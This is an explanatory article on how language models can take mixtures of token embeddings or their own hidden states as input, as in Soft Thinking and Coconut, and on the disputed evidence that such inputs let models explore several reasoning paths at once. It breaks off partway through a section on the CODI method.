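# Feeding language models mixtures of token embeddings or continuous thoughts

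## How a language model's output becomes its next input

Latent reasoning is a family of methods in which a language model carries intermediate results from one step to the next as vectors (lists of numbers) instead of words. An ordinary language model produces a small piece of text, a program appends it to the input, and the model runs again. Researchers have tried two replacements for the piece of text: a weighted average of the vectors that stand for several candidate words, and the vector that the network computes just before it scores candidate words. Some researchers who proposed these inputs hoped that a single vector could carry several lines of reasoning at once, rather than the one that a word carries. Whether it does is disputed, and the answer depends on how a model takes in its own output.

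### One generation step

A language model works on tokens, which are whole words, parts of words or punctuation marks from a fixed list called the vocabulary. GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model that much of the research in this area still relies on, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. The largest version of GPT-2 stores a vector of 1,600 numbers, called a token embedding, for each token. The network receives text as a sequence of these vectors, one for each position. *interpreting GPT* (2020), by the pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist, briefly explains how GPT-2 works.

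The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer adds something to the vector at each position, based partly on the vectors at earlier positions, which it accesses through a mechanism called attention. The output at the last position is the final hidden state, *h*, which has as many entries as an embedding. A matrix *W*, the output head, turns *h* into one score for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of the results. With a vocabulary of two, scores of 1.85 and 1.00 become probabilities of 0.70 and 0.30. Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, write these last two steps as softmax(*Wh*). The whole computation, from input vectors to a probability for every possible next token, is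 one forward pass.

A decoding rule, separate from the forward pass, selects the next token. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token, while sampling draws one at random according to the probabilities. The program then looks up the chosen token's embedding, places it at the next position, and runs another forward pass.

A chain of thought is the working a model generates in this way before it gives an answer. Hao and colleagues use the term for any method that generates intermediate reasoning in language first, whether through prompting or training. A forward pass has a fixed number of layers, so it allows only a fixed number of consecutive operations. A result that appears only near the top of the stack can go through the lower layers again only if it comes back as input. Writing a token and reading it back therefore gives the model more effective depth. Hao and colleagues take this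 point from earlier theoretical work and use it to motivate their own method.

However, a choice among 50,257 tokens conveys at most 15.6 bits, whatever *h* contained. This limit applies to the route from the top of the network back to the bottom, through which only the chosen token's embedding passes. Later positions can still use attention to reach the intermediate vectors that the layers computed at earlier positions, and these may hold traces of rejected candidates. Two papers therefore slightly overstate the loss. Backour (2026), in *The Dynamics of Continuous Mixture Collapse in Language Models*, describes it as the loss of all the information about the other candidates. *The Weight of Silence* (2026), a study of latent reasoning in chess, says that if the hidden state represented real doubt between two next steps, decoding discards that doubt.

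### Three ways to close the loop

*Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues, 2026) gives a general formula for latent reasoning in which the next input is *g*(*h*), a function of the final hidden state *h*. Ordinary decoding fits the same formula if *g* computes softmax(*Wh*), picks a token *k*, and returns its embedding *e*ₖ.

A mixture keeps the probabilities and skips the pick. It multiplies every token's embedding by that token's probability and adds up the results:

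ẽ = Σₖ *p*ₖ*e*ₖ

The Soft Thinking method (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2025) feeds this input to frozen models, meaning models used as released, with no further training for the new kind of input. Such an input is also commonly called a soft token.

Suppose, for illustration, that embeddings had two numbers instead of 1,600, that "add" sat at (4, 0) and "multiply" at (0, 2), and that the model gave them probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. Greedy decoding would feed back (4, 0), and the 0.3 would vanish. The mixture is

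0.7 × (4, 0) + 0.3 × (0, 2) = (2.8, 0.6).

This point lies on the straight line between the two embeddings, three tenths of the way from "add" to "multiply", and is not the embedding of any token. In ordinary training every input vector is the embedding of a single token, so the layers never had to process (2.8, 0.6) or any other point between the two embeddings. Because transformer layers are not linear, the network's response to the mixture need not be 70% of its response to "add" plus 30% of its response to "multiply". It could be close to that blend, close to the response to "add" alone, or unlike either. The mixture is the same as an ordinary input only when one token has a weight of 1 and the rest have a weight of 0.

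In the remaining loop, which is the shortest, *g* does nothing and *h* itself becomes the next input. Coconut, the method of Hao and colleagues, trains a model to work this way. The hidden state takes the place of an embedding, which is possible because the two have the same number of entries. For that step, the model neither picks a token nor averages embeddings. A hidden state used this way is called a continuous thought.

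In *Latent Thoughts Tuning*, Liu, Min and Cheng (2026) combine the two approaches by feeding back a weighted sum of a hidden state and a mixture of token embeddings. They argue that a mixture alone leaves out what the hidden state encodes about the context, and that a raw hidden state lacks the guidance of the vocabulary. In all these methods, the model still produces its final answer as ordinary tokens.

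### Inside and outside the embedding hull

If we add a third token, "divide", to the toy vocabulary at (2, 4), the mixtures of the three tokens fill a triangle with the embeddings at its corners. For instance, weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 on "add", "multiply" and "divide" give (2.6, 1.0). The triangle is the convex hull of the embeddings, which is the set of all their weighted averages with nonnegative weights that sum to 1. In two dimensions, the hull is the region inside a rubber band stretched around the points. A real model has tens of thousands of embeddings in a space of a thousand dimensions or more, but the definition is the same, so every mixture still lies in the hull.

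Papers disagree about how much it helps that a mixture lies in the convex hull of the token embeddings. Wu, Lu and colleagues (2025) write in *LLMs are Single-threaded Reasoners* that a mixture stays within the model's original input space, which lessens the problem of unfamiliar inputs. Zhang and colleagues are more cautious about their own method. They say that mixtures do take the model outside its training conditions, and that generation can break down into repetition if this goes on too long. Their caution seems right, because ordinary training uses only the embeddings themselves, not the points between them. Staying within the hull limits how far an input can be from the embeddings, but it does not guarantee that the layers will handle it well.

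Many different sets of probabilities also average to exactly the same point in the hull, because there are 50,257 tokens and only 1,600 dimensions. The network therefore cannot always determine from the vector alone which tokens were mixed. This is much less of a problem when only a few tokens carry nearly all the weight.

A hidden state can lie outside the hull. Ordinary training shapes *h* so that the output head can turn it into good scores, but it doesn't require *h* to resemble an embedding. In the toy vocabulary, a hidden state of (9, −5) could give "add" by far the highest score while lying well outside the triangle.

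Measurements on real models support this. *Do Recommenders Need to Think in Words?* (Su, Kong and colleagues, 2026) reports that final hidden states in Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, have an average length of about 45, compared with about 3 for input embeddings. An average of vectors cannot be longer than the longest of them, so a typical hidden state in that model falls outside the hull unless some embeddings are far longer than the rest. The paper adds that rescaling would correct the length but not the direction. *LLM Latent Reasoning as Chain of Superposition* (Deng, Pang and colleagues, 2026) reports that hidden states and input embeddings form two clearly separate clusters in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on grade-school math problems. Deng and colleagues say this mismatch causes trouble because pretraining calibrates the earliest layers only on token embeddings.

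The gap between hidden states and input embeddings varies between models. Coconut uses hidden states that have already passed through the network's final normalisation step, which, as Hao and colleagues note, limits their magnitude. GPT-2 also uses one matrix both to embed tokens and to score them, so its input and output spaces are related. Zhang and colleagues say that models above roughly 7 billion parameters usually have two separate matrices, and that the resulting mismatch is hard to repair even with extensive retraining. Results from Liu and colleagues are consistent with this. When they removed the mixture from their hybrid and fed back only hidden states, average accuracy on four sets of mathematics problems fell by 8.0 points in a 3-billion-parameter model with a shared matrix and by 23.5 points in an 8-billion-parameter model with separate ones. The models also differ in size,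 so the comparison does not isolate the effect of sharing a matrix.

### Two meanings of "superposition"

Researchers hope that one vector can carry several lines of reasoning, which they call superposition. The word already had another meaning in the study of neural networks. In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), it means that a network represents more features than it has dimensions. A feature is a property of the input, such as the text being in French or a quotation being open, and corresponds to a direction in the space of hidden states. A space of 1,600 dimensions has room for only 1,600 mutually perpendicular directions, so any further features must overlap with existing ones. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) explains that this overlap can be tolerable because the interference is small and rare when few features are active at a time, and a nonlinear readout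 can suppress it. The active features are all true of the text at once, so they don't compete with one another.

Search candidates compete, as in ProsQA, a set of synthetic puzzles by Hao and colleagues in which a model has to follow links through a graph of invented categories. For example, Rex is a dax, every dax is both a wug and a zug, and the question is whether Rex is a blicket. After one step, "wug" and "zug" are both candidates, and perhaps only one of them leads to the answer. A vector that held both and let later steps extend both would be a superposition of search candidates. Gu and Fu (2026), in *Emergence of Frontier Superposition*, call this sense of superposition "mathematically distinct despite the shared name", and it is the only sense at issue in the debate about mixtures and continuous thoughts.

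Gu and Fu say that the empirical literature has not converged on a definition of superposition, and they define it by exclusion: the vector must not be concentrated on a single candidate, omit any candidate that the search has reached, or contain appreciable amounts of anything else. In *The Illusion of Superposition?*, Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach (2026) require that the hidden state encode a distribution over several possible continuations. They also distinguish forced superposition, which a researcher or a method creates at the input by averaging embeddings, from learned superposition, which arises because training rewards parallel exploration. A mixture is a forced superposition when it enters the network, but only examining the hidden states can show whether several candidates persist through the layers.

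### Information present and information used

Researchers do most of this work with three tools. The logit lens applies the output head to a hidden state from a middle layer, as though the network ended there. Using it, nostalgebraist found that GPT-2's middle layers often give sensible guesses at the next token, which later layers refine, but warned that the lens shows only some of what the hidden state contains. In probing, researchers train a small classifier to predict some property, such as which category the puzzle has reached, from hidden states alone. In ablation, they remove or replace part of the computation, such as all the continuous thoughts, and check whether the answer changes.

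The logit lens and probing can establish that information is present. According to the review *Probing Classifiers* (2021), researchers often take a probe's success as a sign that information can be extracted from a representation, which is a weaker claim than that the network relies on it. For example, a probe might perfectly recover the number of words in the question from a hidden state, even though erasing that information would not change any answer. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal mechanisms of neural networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) urge caution about drawing conclusions from the mere presence of information. Ablation tests more directly whether a network uses the information, but Aswal and colleagues point out that a network may contain several routes to the same answer, so a model that still succeeds without its continuous thoughts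 may have used them when they were available.

Using these tools and tests of accuracy, researchers have arrived at three views. Hao and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues argue that mixtures or continuous thoughts let a model pursue several lines of reasoning at once and delay choosing between them. Wu and colleagues argue that a model given a mixture still follows only the line that belongs to the most probable token, and Rizvi-Martel and colleagues likewise find parallel reasoning only in small models trained from scratch. The third view, which is compatible with the second, is that the new inputs help for other reasons, such as the randomness that Wu and colleagues add to the mixture or the freedom to represent an intermediate result that no word expresses.

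## The case that an unmodified model can reason with mixtures of tokens

Zhang and colleagues posted Soft Thinking, their method for feeding mixtures to frozen models, in May 2025 and presented it later that year at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. They argue that choosing a wrong token early reduces accuracy or wastes tokens. They also say a mixture lets the model explore several reasoning paths in parallel and can express an abstract concept that no single word names. Under the first of these claims about mixtures, a blend of "apples" and "bananas" might stand for both fruits side by side, while under the second it might stand for some third fruit.

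### How Soft Thinking runs

Zhang and colleagues call the vector of next-token probabilities a concept token, and the convex hull of the embeddings the continuous concept space. In practice each mixture contains only a few tokens. The program keeps the 30 most probable tokens (top-k filtering), then the smallest group of them whose probabilities add up to at least 0.95 (top-p filtering), and finally at most *n* of those, with *n* between 5 and 30. Suppose "add" has a probability of 0.60, "multiply" 0.25 and "divide" 0.11, while thousands of other tokens share the remaining 0.04. The program keeps only the three named tokens, rescales their weights to 0.625, 0.260 and 0.115, and feeds in the weighted average of their embeddings. The extra arithmetic takes almost no compute compared with a forward pass.

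The method applies only to reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before answering and close it with an end-of-thinking marker. Once that marker becomes the most probable token, the program stops mixing and the model writes its answer in ordinary sampled tokens. The readable transcript of the reasoning shows the most probable token at each step.

A second rule, Cold Stop, can end the reasoning earlier. At every step the program computes the entropy of the probabilities,

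*H* = −Σₖ *p*ₖ log *p*ₖ,

which is zero when one token is certain and grows as the probability spreads out. Two tokens at 0.70 and 0.30 give an entropy of 0.61, and two at 0.98 and 0.02 give 0.10. If the entropy stays below a threshold τ for *k* steps in a row, the program inserts the end-of-thinking marker itself. Any step above the threshold resets the count. Zhang and colleagues tried thresholds from 0.01 to 0.2 and runs of 128 to 1,024 steps.

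Cold Stop is meant to catch runs that break down into repetition. It triggers after a long stretch of low entropy, which a loop produces because repeated text is easy to predict. During such a stretch each mixture is nearly the embedding of one token, so by the time Cold Stop acts, the model has hardly been mixing tokens for a long while.

### From a sum over paths to a chain of mixtures

Zhang and colleagues support the claim of parallel exploration with a derivation. Let *x* be the question, *t*₁ to *t*ₘ the reasoning tokens and *y* an answer. The probability that the model arrives at *y*, counting every line of reasoning it might write, is

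P(*y* | *x*) = Σ P(*t*₁ | *x*) · P(*t*₂ | *x*, *t*₁) · … · P(*y* | *x*, *t*₁, …, *t*ₘ),

where the sum runs over all possible sequences of reasoning tokens. Nobody can compute it directly. With the vocabulary of about 152,000 tokens that QwQ-32B uses, there are more than 10⁵¹ sequences of just ten tokens. Ordinary sampling follows one of them.

To shrink the sum, the authors take the first token alone:

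P(*y* | *x*) = Σ P(*t*₁ | *x*) · P(*y* | *x*, *t*₁).

They write each token as a list of zeros with a single 1 in that token's place. The average of these lists, weighted by probability, is the concept token *c*₁. Then comes the step that carries the argument:

Σ P(*t*₁ | *x*) · P(*y* | *x*, *t*₁) ≈ P(*y* | *x*, *c*₁).

The left side is the average outcome of running the model separately on each candidate token, while the right side is the outcome of running it once on the average of those tokens. Making the same replacement for every later token gives P(*y* | *x*) ≈ P(*y* | *x*, *c*₁, …, *c*ₘ), which has a single chain of mixtures in place of the whole sum.

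The two sides are equal if the probability of the final answer is a linear function of the input. Suppose a mixture gives "add" a weight of 0.7 and "multiply" a weight of 0.3, and the model gives the right answer a probability of 0.9 after "add" and 0.1 after "multiply". The weighted average is 0.66, so the two sides are equal only if the model also gives the right answer a probability of 0.66 after the mixture. A model that treated the mixture as plain "add" would give it 0.9. Zhang and colleagues describe the step as a linear approximation but do not test whether it holds.

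A curved function can be nearly straight over a short distance, so the approximation is safe when one token has nearly all the weight and the mixture lies close to that token's embedding. But then there is little information about other tokens to preserve. When two tokens have about equal weight, the mixture lies far from both embeddings, and the approximation holds only if the network's response stays close to a straight line across the whole gap between them.

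Even a linear response to each input would not be enough once there are two steps. Suppose the model must get from 2 to 10, and it can write "add 8" (probability 0.7) or "multiply by 5" (0.3). Both work, so ordinary sampling succeeds every time. The chain of mixtures is a 70/30 mixture of "add" and "multiply by", then a 70/30 mixture of "8" and "5", with no record of which number belongs to which operation. A network that responded linearly to each input would give weight to all four pairings, including "add 5" and "multiply by 8", and would put only 0.49 + 0.09 = 0.58 on the right answer. A real network might recover the pairing by attending to what it computed at the earlier position, but the derivation gives no reason to expect this.

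### Earlier experiments with blended inputs

The pairing problem had already come up in practice in *Superposed Decoding* (Shen, Fan and colleagues, 2024), a method meant to produce several autocomplete suggestions with the compute needed for one. The method keeps *k* drafts of a sentence and feeds a frozen Llama-2-7B the weighted average of the drafts' latest tokens. It then pairs each of the model's *k* most probable next tokens with each draft, which makes *k*² candidates, and keeps the best *k*.

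The model's output alone cannot show which next word fits which draft. Shen and colleagues therefore added n-gram models, tables of how often short word sequences occur, built from 200,000 documents. They used these tables to score each continuation against the actual words of each draft. Generating three drafts this way took less than half the time that ordinary sampling needed. The best draft was slightly more fluent than a single ordinary sample, as measured with a larger model, but the second and third were clearly worse. The drafts also tended to differ more in wording than in meaning. In one example, the Titanic "struck" an iceberg in one draft and "hit" it in the others.

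Shen and colleagues tested the linearity condition that Soft Thinking's derivation depends on. They compared the network's response to a blend of tokens with the blend of its responses to the individual tokens, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. The average similarity stayed at or above 0.6 for the first ten steps and then declined. They judged this linear enough for short suggestions, but 0.6 corresponds to an angle of 53 degrees, which is a loose fit. They saw frequent repetition beyond 100 tokens and proposed restarting periodically from a single draft.

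Soft Thinking runs for thousands of steps without n-gram tables or restarts, partly because most of its mixtures put nearly all their weight on one token. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues measured an average entropy of 0.18 for the weights in QwQ-32B. Later measurements found that networks' responses to more even mixtures are far from linear.

In a simpler experiment, Marro, Evangelista and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Implicitly Continuous*, put one blended embedding into an ordinary question and moved it gradually from "apples" to "bananas". Llama 3 answered that the blend was a fruit at every point. When asked whether it was red, the model's answer shifted smoothly from yes to no. The model always identified blends of "cats" and "dogs" as animals, but its answer to whether they meow depended on the blend's position between the two words. Frozen models can evidently give sensible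 answers about points between embeddings, at least when a short prompt contains only one such point.

The most telling result is that Llama 3, Mistral and the first Gemma model gave green as the most common colour for a blend partway between apples and bananas. Marro and colleagues conclude that these models represent a fruit between the two that is neither red nor yellow. If so, the blend behaves like a new concept, as one of the two claims for Soft Thinking holds, rather than like two fruits that the model processes separately.

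A more mundane explanation is that a network may average the scores for two inputs before converting them to probabilities, which amounts to multiplying the probabilities. Suppose "apples" alone gives red 0.70, green 0.28 and yellow 0.02, and "bananas" alone gives the same figures with red and yellow exchanged. For an even blend, averaging the probabilities leaves red and yellow ahead at 0.36 each. Averaging the scores puts green ahead at 0.54, because green is the only colour that is fairly plausible for both fruits. A sum over reasoning paths requires averaging the probabilities, which preserves the share of an answer that only one path supports. If the scores are averaged instead, that answer loses to one that is fairly plausible under both paths.

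### Accuracy and length

Zhang and colleagues tested three open reasoning models of 32 to 70 billion parameters on seven benchmarks. Their mathematics average covers four of these: GSM8K (grade-school problems), MATH500 (competition problems), the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), and GPQA-Diamond, although the last consists of difficult science questions. On this average, QwQ-32B, from Alibaba's Qwen team, scored 83.84% with ordinary sampling and 86.32% with Soft Thinking. The other two models gained 1.71 and 1.11 points. On the three programming benchmarks, the gains were between 0.48 and 0.90 points.

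The average length of the reasoning on the mathematics benchmarks also fell, by 11.6% for QwQ-32B and by 22.4% for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, the largest reduction in the paper. These figures cover only correct solutions, so a run that loops until it reaches the length limit does not count against the method.

Zhang and colleagues use a comparison with greedy decoding to argue that Soft Thinking does more than shorten solutions. On programming problems, Soft Thinking shortened solutions by 16% to 19% with no loss of accuracy. Greedy decoding shortened them by 21.8% to 38.9%, but accuracy fell by 2.5 to 10.5 points. This is a reasonable argument against equating the complete method with greedy decoding, but it leaves open whether the mixtures or the stopping rule made the difference.

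The worked example is 43 × 34. With ordinary tokens, the model splits 34 into 30 and 4, uses 43 × 3 = 129 to find 43 × 30, calculates 43 × 4 = 172, and adds the results to get 1,462. This takes 157 tokens. With mixtures it takes 96, and the printed tokens show the model calculating 43 × 4 = 172 and 43 × 30 = 1,290 directly, then adding them. The probability is spread over several tokens where the model is choosing how to phrase or order the work, and is nearly all on one token during the arithmetic. At steps 36 and 37, both "4" and "30" are candidates for the next multiplication, with "4" more probable, and at step 42 the model multiplies by 4.

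In this example, the model only chooses which of two necessary multiplications to do first, and it picks the one that was already more probable, as greedy decoding would. The transcript is shorter because it leaves out an intermediate product and some wordy transitions. The paper presents this as path exploration across consecutive mixtures, but nothing in the transcript shows the model working on both products at once.

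### What the ablation isolates

The paper's ablation separates the effect of the mixtures from that of Cold Stop. The table combines the ablation results with the ordinary results for QwQ-32B. LiveCodeBench is a set of programming problems. The lengths include incorrect attempts.

| Input during reasoning | AIME 2024 (%) | LiveCodeBench (%) | Average AIME length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tokens, sampled | 76.88 | 62.00 | not reported |
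| Ordinary tokens, greedy | 80.00 | 57.35 | not reported |
| Mixtures without Cold Stop | 73.33 | 56.98 | 12,991 |
| Mixtures with Cold Stop | 83.33 | 62.72 | 11,445 |
| Plain average of the top five tokens | 6.66 | 7.49 | 30,802 |
| Hidden state fed back without training | 0 | 0 | 32,768 (the limit) |

The bottom two rows show how much the form of the input matters. A frozen model cannot use its own final hidden state as an input, as the mismatch between hidden states and embeddings suggests. A plain average of five tokens works little better. When the model is certain that the next digit is 7, a plain average still gives 80% of the weight to four wrong tokens, whereas a probability-weighted mixture gives them almost none. Averaging three tokens seems to do far less damage than averaging five, at least on easier problems. When Rizvi-Martel and colleagues gave the top three tokens equal weight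 and used a stopping rule, QwQ-32B still solved 93.97% of MATH500, compared with 97.08% with ordinary decoding.

Without Cold Stop, mixtures scored below ordinary sampling on both benchmarks, so the advantage in the headline results appears only with this stopping rule. The rule can only end reasoning, which helps when a model stuck in a loop can already give the right answer. Unfamiliar inputs may cause the looping, and stopping it may reveal a real benefit of mixtures, but the gain is too small and uncertain to be strong evidence of one.

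AIME 2024 has 30 problems. Soft Thinking solved 25 of them (83.33%), or 22 without Cold Stop, while ordinary sampling solved about 23 on average over 16 attempts per problem. For all three models, about two thirds of the gain in the mathematics average comes from AIME. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) reports that nine models' scores on small benchmarks such as this one had standard deviations of 5 to 15 points when only the random seed changed. Soft Thinking's AIME improvement of 6.45 points over ordinary sampling is near the low end of that range.

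Zhang and colleagues also report the best-performing of 16 combinations of stopping settings, and don't mention choosing it on separate problems. They ran no comparable search for the ordinary baseline, so the comparison is biased towards Soft Thinking. If the 16 settings were equally good and their scores varied independently with a standard deviation of 5 points, the best would beat their average by about 9 points by chance. The true bias is probably smaller because the runs are far from independent, since changing the stopping rule leaves the reasoning before the stop unchanged.

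Rizvi-Martel and colleagues ran the missing comparison, ordinary tokens with a stopping rule, on QwQ-32B. The rule, based on the probability of the top token, made almost no difference. Ordinary decoding scored 77.29% on AIME 2024 with the same average length whether or not the rule was used, so the rule apparently never took effect there. Mixtures with the rule scored 75.83% or 76.25%, depending on the threshold. They call their results similar but not identical to the original ones and suspect that numerical precision explains the difference. "Similar" is too generous for AIME, because mixtures scored higher than ordinary tokens in the original results and lower in these. The reduction in reasoning length did partly reproduce, at 7% to 12%.

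Better stopping rules can shorten ordinary written reasoning by more than that. *LYNX* (2025) uses a small classifier on the model's hidden states to determine when to stop. It saved over half the tokens on AIME 2024 at the usual accuracy, and the models tested included QwQ-32B. *Early Stopping for Large Reasoning Models via Confidence Dynamics* (Razaviyayn and Feizi, 2026) reports savings of 25% to 50% from tracking the model's confidence in its intermediate answers. Shorter reasoning is therefore weak evidence that each mixture replaces several tokens.

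### Results from other groups

Independent tests of Soft Thinking on frozen models have mostly found that it lowers accuracy. *SwiReasoning* (Shi, Asi and colleagues, 2025) used it as a baseline with the recommended settings. Soft Thinking's average accuracy over five mathematics and science benchmarks was below that of ordinary sampling for all four models tested, by 1.5 to 2.2 points for three Qwen3 models and by 7.9 points for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Wu and colleagues also found lower accuracy, which they attribute to models following only the most probable token.

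The newest results are mixed. Yu, Sun and colleagues (2026) found in *CoTS* that Soft Thinking raised the average score of Qwen3.5-4B from 71.82% to 73.86% and of Qwen3.5-9B from 76.27% to 78.04%, but lowered that of Gemma-4-12B-IT from 81.85% to 70.21%. The Qwen gains are somewhat doubtful because Qwen3.5-4B solved only 85.44% of the grade-school problems with ordinary sampling, while Shi and colleagues report 90.44% for the older and much smaller Qwen3-1.7B. Something other than reasoning ability, such as unfinished runs or badly formatted answers, may have lowered the baseline.

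Both groups got better results by using mixtures more sparingly. Shi and colleagues switch to mixtures when the model's uncertainty rises and back to ordinary tokens when it falls. This gained about 2 points over ordinary sampling. Yu and colleagues sample an ordinary token at every step and blend in a mixture. The mixture's weight grows with the probability of the second most likely token but never exceeds one half. This raised Qwen3.5-9B to 81.48%, although the weight averaged only about 4%. When they fixed the weight at that average, so that every input was almost entirely an ordinary token, the model still scored 78.97%, slightly above full Soft Thinking.

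## The case that a trained model can search in continuous thoughts

Coconut, short for "chain of continuous thought", trains a model to use its own hidden states as input, which a frozen model cannot do. Hao and colleagues, at Meta and the University of California, San Diego, published it in December 2024, five months before Soft Thinking. They argue that a model trained this way learns to search, with an early continuous thought keeping several next steps open and later thoughts dropping those that do not lead to the answer.

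### Two modes and a staged curriculum

A Coconut model works like any other language model in language mode, but in latent mode it takes each final hidden state directly as its next input. Two special tokens mark where latent mode begins and ends. The program inserts the opening marker right after the question. To place the closing marker, Hao and colleagues tried using a small classifier to end latent mode and fixing the number of thoughts. The two methods worked about equally well, so they mostly used a fixed number. With three thoughts, the input consists of the question's token embeddings, the opening marker, the hidden states *h*₁, *h*₂ and *h*₃, the closing marker, and then the answer's tokens as the model writes them.

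Training starts from written solutions, such as "Tom is a terpus. Every terpus is a brimpus. Every brimpus is a lempus." In the first stage, the model learns to write all three sentences and then the answer. In the next stage, a continuous thought replaces the first sentence, and the model learns to write the other two. Each later stage replaces one more sentence, until only continuous thoughts come between the question and the answer. Hao and colleagues used one thought per removed step for logic puzzles and two for arithmetic.

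The loss is the usual one for language models, but it covers only the text that comes after the thoughts. If *z*₁ to *z*ₙ are the thoughts at some stage, training minimises

−log P(remaining steps and answer | question, *z*₁, …, *z*ₙ).

This formula has no term for the deleted sentences. Training rewards a thought only for making the later text more probable, and Hao and colleagues stress that the objective does not encourage the thought to compress the sentence it replaced. The thought can therefore hold several categories at once, although the loss doesn't require it to.

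Training a model to reason in continuous thoughts is slow because each thought depends on the ones before it, so *n* thoughts require *n* + 1 forward passes in sequence. With written reasoning, the correct text is available in advance, so one forward pass can process every position together. Storing earlier results avoids repeated work, but the passes must still run one after another. *Final Checkpoints Are Not Enough* (2026), a study of how latent reasoning develops during training, reports about 36 GPU-hours for training Coconut on ProsQA with GPT-2, a very small model by current standards.

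### A ProsQA puzzle

Hao and colleagues built ProsQA to require search. Each puzzle asks which of two invented categories a named individual belongs to. One of their examples has 23 statements and asks whether Tom is a lempus or a scrompus. The statements that can be reached from Tom form this graph:

| Links from Tom | Categories first reached | Where they lead |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | terpus, dumpus | terpus → fompus, gerpus, brimpus, lorpus; dumpus → nothing |
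| 2 | fompus, gerpus, brimpus, lorpus | fompus → yerpus; gerpus → brimpus, lorpus; brimpus → lempus; lorpus → nothing |
| 3 | yerpus, lempus | nothing |

The shortest solution goes from Tom to terpus to brimpus to lempus. Other statements connect scrompus to Alex and Davis, but never to Tom. A model that writes one link at a time can go wrong at the first step by choosing dumpus, or at the second by choosing lorpus. Breadth-first search avoids guessing by following every link from Tom, then every link from the categories it has reached, until it finds one of the two options.

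Each puzzle has a path to exactly one of its two options, so guessing gets half the puzzles right. On average, a puzzle has 23 nodes, 36 links and a shortest path of 3.8 links.

### The 2024 results on GPT-2

Hao and colleagues trained GPT-2 separately on ProsQA, on GSM8K-style arithmetic problems, and on ProntoQA, an older set of true-or-false logic puzzles with fewer distracting branches. The table gives accuracy in percent. A pause token is a learned filler token that is the same every time, so it adds computation but does not feed any result back as input.

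| Training | ProsQA | ProntoQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written chain of thought | 77.5 | 98.8 | 42.9 |
| Answer only | 76.7 | 93.8 | 16.5 |
| Coconut | 97.0 | 99.8 | 34.1 |
| Coconut without the staged curriculum | 76.1 | 52.4 | 14.4 |
| Same curriculum, pause tokens as thoughts | 96.6 | 100.0 | 24.1 |
| Same curriculum, nothing in place of the steps | 95.5 | 99.9 | 21.6 |

Coconut scored almost 20 points higher than written reasoning on ProsQA and generated 14 tokens per question instead of 49. ProntoQA left little room for improvement. On GSM8K, Coconut scored 8.8 points lower but took 0.09 seconds per problem instead of 0.26.

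The ProsQA result is weaker support for search than it first appears. Models that had pause tokens, or nothing, in place of the removed steps did nearly as well as Coconut, while Coconut without the curriculum did no better than a model trained on answers alone. The curriculum, which gradually removes written steps, therefore accounts for almost all of the gain. Hao and colleagues acknowledge that computational capacity may not be the bottleneck in the two sets of logic puzzles. The written baseline was also weak, since GPT-2 scored less than one point higher when it wrote out the steps than when it answered directly.

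The GSM8K results are better evidence that feeding back hidden states improves accuracy. A model trained this way scored 10 points higher than one trained with the same curriculum but with pause tokens instead. Accuracy also rose as Hao and colleagues increased the number of thoughts per step from zero to one to two, but with three, training became unstable and accuracy fell slightly. However, these arithmetic problems mostly require a sequence of calculations rather than a search through alternatives, so the gain could come from extra serial computation alone.

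### Reading the search from the next word

The evidence for breadth-first search comes from a probe of one trained Coconut model. Hao and colleagues inserted the closing marker after *k* thoughts, with *k* from 0 to 6, so that the model had to write out the rest of the reasoning. In Tom's puzzle, one thought replaces "Tom is a terpus", and the next sentence should be "Every terpus is a brimpus". The first category the model writes therefore indicates where the unwritten step ended.

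The probe covers every candidate category, including those the model doesn't write. For each candidate, Hao and colleagues multiplied the probabilities of the tokens in its name and treated the product as an estimate of how promising that branch is.

The main example is a puzzle about Alex, who belongs directly to four categories: lempus, sterpus, zhorpus and grimpus. After one thought, "lempus" had the highest probability, but only 0.33. A greedy search would have followed lempus, but after two thoughts the model gave a probability of 0.87 to "rorpus", which is reached through grimpus. With one thought, the model wrote a path to an irrelevant category, and with two it wrote a correct path. A separate model trained on written reasoning reached a dead end in the same puzzle and then invented the link "Every yumpus is a rempus".

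To check for the same pattern across the test set, Hao and colleagues added up the probabilities of the top one, two and three candidates. Probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2 would give widely spaced totals of 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9, while 0.87, 0.08 and 0.03 would give closely spaced totals of 0.87, 0.95 and 0.98. The measured gaps were wide after the first thought and narrower after the second. Hao and colleagues interpreted this as a move from parallel exploration to a more focused search. Using more thoughts also raised accuracy and led to fewer invented links and fewer paths to the wrong target.

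They propose that delay would help because a category close to the end of its branch has few continuations, which makes it easier to tell whether it leads to the target. In their measurements, the model separated correct from incorrect categories more clearly near the end of a branch. A model that could postpone its choice by a step or two would then be choosing among options that are easier to tell apart.

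The probabilities fit this account, but they would also fit a model that was only uncertain. If a model has not determined which of four categories leads to the target, training favors spreading its probability over them, whether or not it is exploring any of them. Ordinary language models often produce such spreads. The forward pass that produces the probabilities can also attend to the whole puzzle, so it might compute the candidates from the puzzle instead of taking them from the thought. The narrowing would also occur in a model that followed a single path and got further along it with each pass.

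The probe does show that the model had not irrevocably chosen "lempus" after one thought. To establish breadth-first search, researchers would have to find the candidates in the thought itself and show that later steps extend them. Later proofs establish that a thought can hold a set of candidates in principle, but not whether training produces such a thought.

### CODI replaces the curriculum with a teacher

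Shen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *CODI*, blame Coconut's poor arithmetic on its curriculum. If the model learns one stage badly, or forgets it, the error carries over into every later stage. Their method trains continuous thoughts in a single stage by making a model imitate itself.

The same network performs two tasks during training. As the teacher, it reads the question and learns to write the correct steps and answer. As the student, it reads the question and learns to write the answer after producing six continuous thoughts. A small two-layer network with a normalisation step transforms each hidden state before it goes back into the main network, whereas Coconut feeds the hidden state back unchanged.

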